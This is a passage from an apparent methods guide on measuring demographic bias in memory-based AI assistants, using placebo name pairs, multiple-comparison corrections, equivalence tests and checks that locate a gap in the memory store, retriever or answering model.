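The tester should use the developer's normal settings and accept the noise, rather than set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise, because it changes the system being measured. A model that gives the right answer 60% of the time might give it every time at temperature zero, which would hide the errors that users get. Setting the temperature to zero also doesn't always remove the noise. In Bellibatlu and colleagues'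 tests, it removed all disagreement in three of four models running on their own computer, but left disagreement in 2.3% of comparisons for a model they reached over the internet.

A tester can also use repeated runs to check the whole analysis. Kaplan had 40 versions of his models answer every question twice and compared each version with itself. On one set of questions, the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in two of the 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance. If a tester compares side A with itself and finds a significant gap much more often than one time in 20, the error bars are too narrow.

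### When something irrelevant changes

Any new name changes the text, which a rerun does not. Suppose placebo pairs such as Emily and Claire, whose names signal the same group, flip 7% of the answers. Then five of the eight points in the main flip rate come from randomness, two more come from changing a name at all, and only one is left for race. With 1,000 questions for each kind of pair, the standard error of that one-point difference is about 1.2 points even if the questions are independent, so the 8% flip rate is weak evidence of an effect of race.

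The placebo baseline need not be close to the noise floor. Swapping two names of the same gender changed many answers in older models, and irrelevant labels can sway newer ones too. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tested the effect of such labels on language models that judge which of two texts is better. Both texts came from the same model, so the labels should not have mattered. With an ordinary prompt, the labels shifted four judges' verdicts towards the favoured side by 0.18 to 0.49, where zero means no effect. One special prompting method reduced the shift to 0.01 or less.

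Placebo gaps need different treatment from placebo flips, because a gap has a direction. Subtracting a placebo gap from the gap between a white name and a Black name removes no noise and only replaces one white name with another. Suppose accuracy is 87% for Emily, 86% for Claire and 85% for Lakisha. Subtracting the one-point gap between Emily and Claire from the two-point gap between Emily and Lakisha leaves one point, which is the gap between Claire and Lakisha.

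The tester should instead look at how widely placebo gaps vary. One way is to build 200 placebo pairs, draw 20 of them, choose at random which twin in each pair counts as side A, and calculate the average gap. Repeating the draw and the random choice 10,000 times shows how large a gap the design produces when race plays no part. If 2,300 of the 10,000 averages are at least two points in either direction, the observed two-point gap is not unusual.

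This comparison works only if the main test also uses many names. If all 20 pairs use the names Emily and Lakisha, the name is the cluster and each group has only one, so adding lives will not help.

### Drift above the noise floor

A tester can measure accuracy and flip rates only when the answers can be compared. *SYMBOLICDRIFT*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, applies the idea of a noise floor to questions that have no right answer. It reports that, across four models and 13 kinds of user information, adding one irrelevant line about the user to a model's memory raised the drift in the model's reasoning to between 20 and 80 percent above that model's noise floor.

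*DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) appears to describe a fuller version of the same method. Its 422 questions require weighing one consideration against another, and their answers shouldn't depend on who is asking. A language model labels each step of the written reasoning with one of 11 kinds of value, such as respect for culture or emotional connection. The drift score compares the sequence of labels with and without the added line. If one of three labels changes, the score is typically 1/3, and if all three change to something new, it is 1.

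In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to ask a neighbour if her African children were adopted. Without any stored information, the model's answer is yes, and its reasoning is about respect. When the memory contains the note "I describe myself as conventionally attractive", all three labels change and the answer becomes that the user was not necessarily wrong.

Fang and colleagues checked the method with additions that should have no effect and others that should have a large one. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

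| Text added before the question | Rise in drift above the noise floor |
|---|---|
| Meaningless filler, spaces or punctuation | 11% (not significant) |
| An irrelevant fact about the user | roughly 30–50% |
| A major life event, such as a divorce | 78% |

These percentages are relative to the noise floor. In the main example, an increase of 20 to 80 percent over the 5% floor would give a flip rate between 6% and 9%. The placebo pairs have a flip rate of 7%, which is already 40 percent above the floor.

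The experiment is good evidence that irrelevant personal information changes how models reason, and that the effect is larger than ordinary randomness. It is weaker evidence of bias against particular groups. Meaningless filler contains no fact about anyone, so it is not a placebo in the sense used here. The other categories, which include lines such as "I have a visible birthmark," are a better comparison. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, all ten categories had similar effects, between 0.77 and 0.90 standard deviations on one measure. Being trans or disabled usually ranked near the top, but the differences between categories were small compared with the effect of adding any personal fact. The life events were also several sentences long, so length may explain part of their larger effect. Drift has no direction, so a high score doesn't mean the user got a worse answer.

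### Many groups, many tests

Testing several groups, cues and types of question soon produces dozens of comparisons. If there is no bias anywhere, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. Two standard corrections are Holm's method, which limits the chance of any false finding, and the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results declared significant.

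Suppose a tester compares white women with five other groups, and one comparison gives the 0.025 from McNemar's test.

| p-value | Holm's limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.018 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.025 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.21 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.60 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Holm's method works up from the smallest p-value and stops at the first one that exceeds its limit, so it counts only the first result as significant. Benjamini–Hochberg finds the largest p-value that is within its limit and counts that result and all those before it as significant, three in total. Holm suits a public accusation of bias, and Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for problems to investigate further. The tester should choose a method before looking at the results and count every comparison, including those with unremarkable results.

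Comparisons that share a reference group are also not independent. Young and Matthews compared seven groups with white men. They point out that seven differences with the same sign are not seven separate pieces of evidence, because anything unusual in the answers about white men affects all seven. The name Greg Baker had this effect in their first study.

Instead of running each comparison separately, a tester can fit one statistical model to all the data. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) does this for six language models on 1,497 shared questions in 14 subjects, and shows that with only two language models the method gives the same results as Miller's formulas. In a paired test, the groups would replace the language models and the lives would replace the subjects. The comparisons between groups still need a correction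 afterwards. Software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) handles the pairing, clustering and correction, so a tester has little reason to leave them out.

### How many lives a small gap needs

The smallest gap a test will detect 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, is 2.8 standard errors. For the 20 pairs, that is 4.6 points. If the true gap is two points, this test has about a 23% chance of detecting it.

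Turning the formula round gives the number of independent questions needed for a gap of δ:

$$n = \frac{2.8^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.0796}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}560$$

Here σ² is the variance of the differences between the sides, which equals the flip rate minus the square of the gap. Clustering multiplies the number of questions needed by 3.45, to about 5,400, or 108 pairs with 50 questions each. With ten questions per pair, the tester would need about 227 pairs but fewer than 2,300 questions. Detecting a gap of one point instead of two takes roughly four times as many pairs in either design.

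*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, a network of governments that includes Britain, Japan and the United States, advises evaluators to balance the number of questions and repeated runs against their budget. It also recommends varied questions, so that quirks shared by similar ones have less influence. By the same reasoning, the budget for a test using paired timelines is better spent on more lives.

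Small tests also exaggerate the gaps they find. With a standard error of 1.66 points, only measured gaps above about 3.2 points are significant, so a true gap of two points can reach significance only when chance has inflated it. In a preliminary run, Kaplan saw a drop of about 18 points in one kind of behaviour. He chose that behaviour for further study partly because the drop was so clear, and found a drop of 12 points when he used new questions. A tester who finds a gap while exploring should confirm it on new lives before reporting its size.

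### Claiming that there is no gap

After allowing for clustering, the two-point gap is not significant. But a test this small would miss most gaps of that size, so the result does not show that the system treats both groups equally. To show that any gap is acceptably small, the tester needs an equivalence test. The tester first sets a margin, which is the largest acceptable gap in either direction. The test succeeds if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within that margin of zero.

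In the example, that interval runs from −0.7 to 4.7 points, so the tester can't claim equivalence within three points, or even within four. The tester can say that side A's advantage is probably no more than 4.7 points. Kaplan reports this sort of bound whenever he finds no change, so readers can decide whether it is small enough.

The conclusion depends largely on the equivalence margin. Young and Matthews called two pain ratings equivalent if they differed by less than one point on a ten-point scale, which is half the change that matters clinically. They conceded that this was generous and also tried stricter margins. On the cases written by clinicians, 237 of 238 comparisons were equivalent even within a quarter of a point. The results for opioid prescribing were much less certain, because their first study found no significant difference but could not rule out one of about 20 percentage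 points.

For a personal assistant, a two-point margin would allow up to 20 extra errors per 1,000 questions for one group. If the true gap were zero and the flip rate stayed at 8%, the tester would need about 120 pairs with 50 questions each for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within that margin.

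## What a gap shows about the system and its real users

The fifth premise is that a gap between invented twins carries over to the system's real users, but whether it does depends on the cause. A reader that miscounts for anyone called Lakisha will probably also miscount in a real Lakisha's records. But if the gap arises because the retriever handles a generator's stock phrases poorly, real users may not be affected, since their diaries may never contain those phrases. The tester should therefore find which part of the system produces the gap before asking whom else it affects.

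### Locating the gap

Suppose the pairs differ only in the name, and the system answers 80% of questions correctly on Emily's side and 74% on Lakisha's. The tester can follow the information through the system:

1. Compare the stores. The program that made the answer key knows which episodes each question needs, so the tester can check whether both twins' stored notes still contain those facts.
2. Compare the retrieved entries. For each question, count how many of the needed episodes reach the reader.
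3. Give the reader the correct episodes for both twins, in their original wording, and see whether the gap remains.

| First difference between the twins | Gap when the reader has the correct episodes | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Stored notes | Disappears | The store |
| Retrieved entries | Disappears | The retriever |
| None | Remains | The reader |
| Stored notes or retrieved entries | Shrinks but remains | The reader and an earlier part |
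| None | Disappears | The reader, but only when irrelevant entries surround the evidence |

The problem in the last row is easy to miss. A reader might count three dental visits equally well under either name when given only those entries, but miscount more often for Lakisha when there are 20 others. The third step removes the other entries, so these extra errors disappear. The tester can catch them by also giving the reader the entries that the system retrieved for Emily, with the name changed to Lakisha. If Lakisha's score rises from 74% to 79%, five of the six points in the gap came from steps before the reader.

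In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) used this kind of substitution on a system that remembers conversations containing pictures. They replaced the output of one stage at a time with a correct version and checked whether the answer recovered. They traced 394 of 467 wrong answers to a stage this way. Of these, 34% came from retrieval, 18% from writing the original note, 10% from updating a note later, and 38% from the answering model.

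Early errors can look like good evidence. In one example, the system labelled a picture of a wallflower as frangipani and later cited that record when asked for photos of frangipani. A tester should therefore compare each twin's notes with both the original timeline and the other twin's notes.

Jiang and colleagues also planted errors in the memory to see how the answers changed. Of 267 answers that became wrong, 209 recovered when they restored the missing or altered fact. Another 55 were chance changes, or also occurred after a harmless reordering of sentences. Without these checks, they would have overcounted the failures caused by the planted errors by about a quarter. The tester faces the same risk here, so each step should include repeated runs.

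A large gap is more likely to come from storage or retrieval than from the reader. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, combined three ways of storing conversations with three ways of searching them. Depending on the combination, the reader lacked the information it needed on 11% to 46% of questions. It had a relevant entry but still answered wrongly on only 4% to 8%, so these errors alone are unlikely to explain a six-point gap. The 11% to 46% includes questions about facts that the store never kept, so unlike the first two steps above, it doesn't separate a faulty store from a faulty retriever.

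### Fairness in retrieval

Most research on fairness in retrieval is about systems that search shared document collections, such as Wikipedia, rather than one person's records, but it still shows why the tester has to check the retriever and the final answers separately.

In *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025) added 21 demographic terms, one at a time, to each of 100 texts. Three small models then judged the sentiment of each text with the help of four retrieved online comments. Adding a term changed the number of toxic comments among the four in 28.5% of the 2,100 pairs, and changed the models' verdicts in 18.0% to 33.0%.

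Oliveira and colleagues conclude that bias in retrieval is the main cause of the changed verdicts, but their experiment can't establish this because they never gave a model the same comments for both versions of a text. The retrieved comments changed 599 times, but the steadiest model's verdict changed only 377 times, so at least 222 of the retrieval changes had no effect on its verdict. They also compared each term only with no term at all, so they can't rule out that an irrelevant word such as "left-handed" would have disturbed the search just as much.

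Retrieval and answers can favour different groups, and equal retrieval does not guarantee equal answers. In *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Park, Rong and colleagues, 2026), each question has two correct answers, a man and a woman, and the system should choose "both". The researchers measured how much more often it named only the man than only the woman. In one dataset, the retriever found the woman's article more often on eight of nine topics, yet the system favoured the man on four. Balancing the numbers of retrieved articles about men and women reduced the average disparity from 1.56 to 1.12 percentage points in another dataset, but raised it from 1.69 to 1.93 in this one.

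Dehghan and McDonald (2026), in *Who Benefits from RAG?*, examined whether retrieval widens a model's existing performance gaps between kinds of topic, such as popular and obscure places. When Gemma 2 9B wrote short geography articles, scored by their overlap with the real articles, the gap between the best- and worst-scoring popularity groups was 8.3 points without retrieval and 20.8 with keyword search. When models wrote titles for geography articles, retrieval usually narrowed the gaps.

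A personal assistant needs the user's records to answer, so the nearest equivalent is to compare its answers from retrieved entries with its answers from the whole history, when that fits in the model's context. Dehghan and McDonald's other measures carry over more directly. They track how often a group's documents reach the model, how much each document improves the answer when the model sees it alone, and whether the final answer draws on it. For Lakisha, these measures would show whether a missing May dental visit never reached the model or reached it but was left out of the count.

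### Turning memories on and off

A tester who suspects a particular memory can remove it and ask the question again. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses this test to decide what a chatbot should remember. In its example, a user asks for a restaurant for a vegetarian colleague, and the system stores that the user is vegetarian. Weeks later, the system won't recommend a steakhouse for the user's own birthday.

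Their method generates three test requests for each memory. The first should benefit from the memory, the second should be unrelated to it, and the third changes the situation so that using it could do harm. A model answers each request with and without the memory. One judge picks the better answer without knowing which was produced with the memory, and another decides whether the memory caused the difference.

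The second judge matters because two answers can differ by chance. The full method agreed with users' own decisions about what to store in 75.2% of 1,079 cases, but in only 55.1% without that judge. Storing everything would have scored 72.2%, so by this measure the method is only slightly better than no filter. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) takes a similar precaution when an AI agent completes a task without memory but fails it with memory. Its instructions for finding the cause are to attribute a difference to memory only when evidence links the agent's behaviour to something in the memory.

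The most useful request in a paired test is one unrelated to the memory. Suppose Lakisha's memory store contains a note about her church, and the system answers her dental question wrongly more often than Emily's. If the gap closes over repeated runs without the note, the note is a cause. If the gap remains, the tester can restore the note and remove a different one.

Memory can also change how a system treats people over time. In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 interactions between a user and a model. They rewrote up to 30% of the user's messages to include prejudiced remarks, such as blaming a setback at work on some group. Every 20 interactions, they asked the model to score imaginary people who differed only in group, on matters such as likely salary or creditworthiness.

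When 30% of messages contained prejudiced remarks, the spread between groups' average scores for DeepSeek-V3.1 grew by 5.65 points on a 100-point scale after 80 interactions with the memory system Mem0, but by only 1.72 points with another memory system, Letta. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash changed little. Prejudice about one kind of group also often spread to other kinds.

These results show that biased material in memory can affect later decisions, and that the design of the memory matters. They don't show that a system responds to its owner's identity, because Ma and colleagues put the bias in the user's remarks and then asked about other people. To test for a response to identity, a tester could give Emily and Lakisha the same conversations, with or without biased remarks, and see whether their results diverge. The experiment also gives testers a reason to ask the questions at several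 points as the store fills up, since a gap absent after a week of entries might appear after a year.

### The label and the history

Even perfect pairs can miss most of what a group of users experiences. Groups may differ in how much of their lives they record, which dialect they write in, and what happens to them, and a pair that differs only in a name holds all of this fixed. Rerunning the simulated life for each group would vary these things, but only according to the tester's guesses. Testers can replace those guesses with real histories from users who agree to share them.

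Suppose a tester collects histories from groups A and B and asks the same types of question about each. The system answers 88% correctly for group A. When the tester relabels the same histories as group B's, the score is 87%. Group B's own histories score 80%. The gap then splits into two parts, as it did for Emily and Lakisha:

$$88-80 = \underbrace{(88-87)}_{\text{label}} + \underbrace{(87-80)}_{\text{histories}} = 1+7$$

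Group B gets eight more wrong answers per 100 questions, but the paired test detects only the one-point effect of the label. A developer who ran only that test might report that the system serves both groups almost equally.

As before, the split depends on whose histories the tester relabels. Suppose group B's histories score 83% when relabelled as group A's.

| | Labelled A | Labelled B |
|---|---|---|
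| Group A's histories | 88% | 87% |
| Group B's histories | 83% | 80% |

If we measure the label's effect in the bottom row instead, the label accounts for three points and the histories for five. The label might matter more in group B's histories because other details there reinforce it, or because harder records leave more room for mistakes. Neither split is more correct, so the tester should report all four scores. Here, the label accounts for one to three of the eight points and the histories for the rest.

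The table simplifies what happens when a tester relabels a real history. Changing the name leaves the dialect, neighbourhood and religious holidays in place, and real conversation histories can affect a model differently from names. If the tester changed only the name, the "label" effect is the effect of a name in a record that may still indicate the original group.

One possible reason for the part of the gap due to the histories is density, the number of episodes that bear on a question. Accuracy in TimelineQA fell steeply as that number rose. If group B logs twice as many meals, its questions about meals require more counting. To check this, the tester could compare only questions that depend on similar numbers of episodes. If this part of the gap then shrinks from seven points to three, density probably explains much of it, although people who log more may differ in other ways.

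Sparse records can hide wrong answers from the scores. Suppose a user went to the dentist three times but recorded only two visits. The answer key comes from the record, so the system gets full marks for answering two, even though the user gets the wrong number. If this happens more often in one group, that group gets worse service with no gap in measured accuracy. The tester can find this out only by asking users about their lives or by checking another source, such as the dentist's bills.

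### Comparing groups directly

An older approach compares accuracy across groups without using pairs. In *Toward Deconfounding the Influence of Entity Demographics for Question Answering Accuracy*, Gor, Webster and Boyd-Graber (2021) did this with general-knowledge questions about people. The table shows their results for Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

| People the question concerns | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
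|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 433 | 177 | 71.0% |
| Women | 161 | 35 | 82.1% |
| Both | 9 | 29 | 23.7% |

The system did 11 points better on questions about women than on questions about men. But many of the women in this dataset were entertainers, a subject the system handled well. When Gor and colleagues allowed for profession and how hard the questions seemed, the person's gender no longer had a significant effect. They warned of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within its parts. They could say little about women scientists, for example, because there were few questions about them.

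*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that could search the web. On one of the three datasets, TriviaQA, search results improved accuracy for every group. Across the datasets, search results created some significant links between group and accuracy and removed others. Glaese and colleagues note that accuracy on questions about a group does not directly measure how useful the system is to members of that group. Personal timelines largely avoid this problem because the person in the record is usually the person asking.

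Comparisons between groups of real users are open to confounding. Suppose a system answers 90% of simple lookups and 50% of counting questions correctly for everyone. If lookups make up 80% of group A's questions and 60% of group B's, group A scores 82% and group B 74%. The eight-point gap comes entirely from the mix of questions. Differences in phones, languages, record length and willingness to share data can have similar effects. Statistical adjustment can correct only for the differences that the tester measured.

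Direct comparison also needs many more people, because it has no matched pairs to cancel out individual differences. If accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 points, the tester needs about 55 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an eight-point gap, and more than 3,500 per group for a one-point gap. Relabelling is much better at detecting small effects of a label, because it compares each history with a relabelled copy of itself.

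The two methods therefore work best together, because direct comparison can reveal the full eight-point gap and relabelling can show how little of it comes from the name. Gor and colleagues suggested swapping in people from other demographic groups as future work.

### Invented lives and rare cues

Real histories are hard to get, so most tests will keep using invented ones. Zhang and colleagues wrote artificial conversations for *ConMem* because real ones raised privacy concerns and users can hardly remember their own chat histories. They acknowledge that real histories may look different.

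The main risk is that the generated lives lack variety. If the generator never creates someone who shares custody of a child, works for three delivery companies or keeps notes in two languages, the test can't reveal that a system handles such lives badly. Generating another 10,000 lives with the same program would make the error bars smaller without adding any of these people. The tester can look for omissions by showing the list of possible events to people from the groups concerned and asking what is missing.

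Invented lives can also exaggerate a gap. Jiang and colleagues found that early errors were most harmful when no other record held the same fact. Emily's timeline mentions each dental visit once, so losing one note makes the count wrong. A real archive might also contain a calendar entry, a receipt and a message to a friend about the visit. A store that loses more of Lakisha's notes than Emily's could therefore produce a six-point gap in the test and a smaller one with real users.

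A cue's effect on a group's overall accuracy also depends on how often real users provide it, just as the effect of a conviction depends on how often the reader receives it. If an explicit statement of race lowers accuracy by five points but reaches the reader in only 2% of group B's questions, the group's overall accuracy falls by 0.1 points. If dialect lowers accuracy by only one point but does so in half of the questions, overall accuracy falls by 0.5 points.

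### When the test finds nothing

An equivalence test can show that a gap is acceptably small, but only for the cues, lives and questions that the tester used. Gor and colleagues were cautious about their null results because fewer than a quarter of the questions in most of their datasets were about women. They excluded many smaller groups for lack of data.

A system that fails on nearly every question shows no gap, and neither does one that refuses them all. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which measures whether a system favours one group's answers over another's, notes that refusing every question would give a bias score of zero. The tester should publish each side's accuracy and refusal rates along with the gap.

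Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel, as in the earlier example of counting and date questions. In one of Park and colleagues' datasets, the system favoured women on five topics and men on four. Across five of these nine topics, the gaps averaged only 0.04 percentage points in women's favour, although their average size regardless of direction was 1.75 points.
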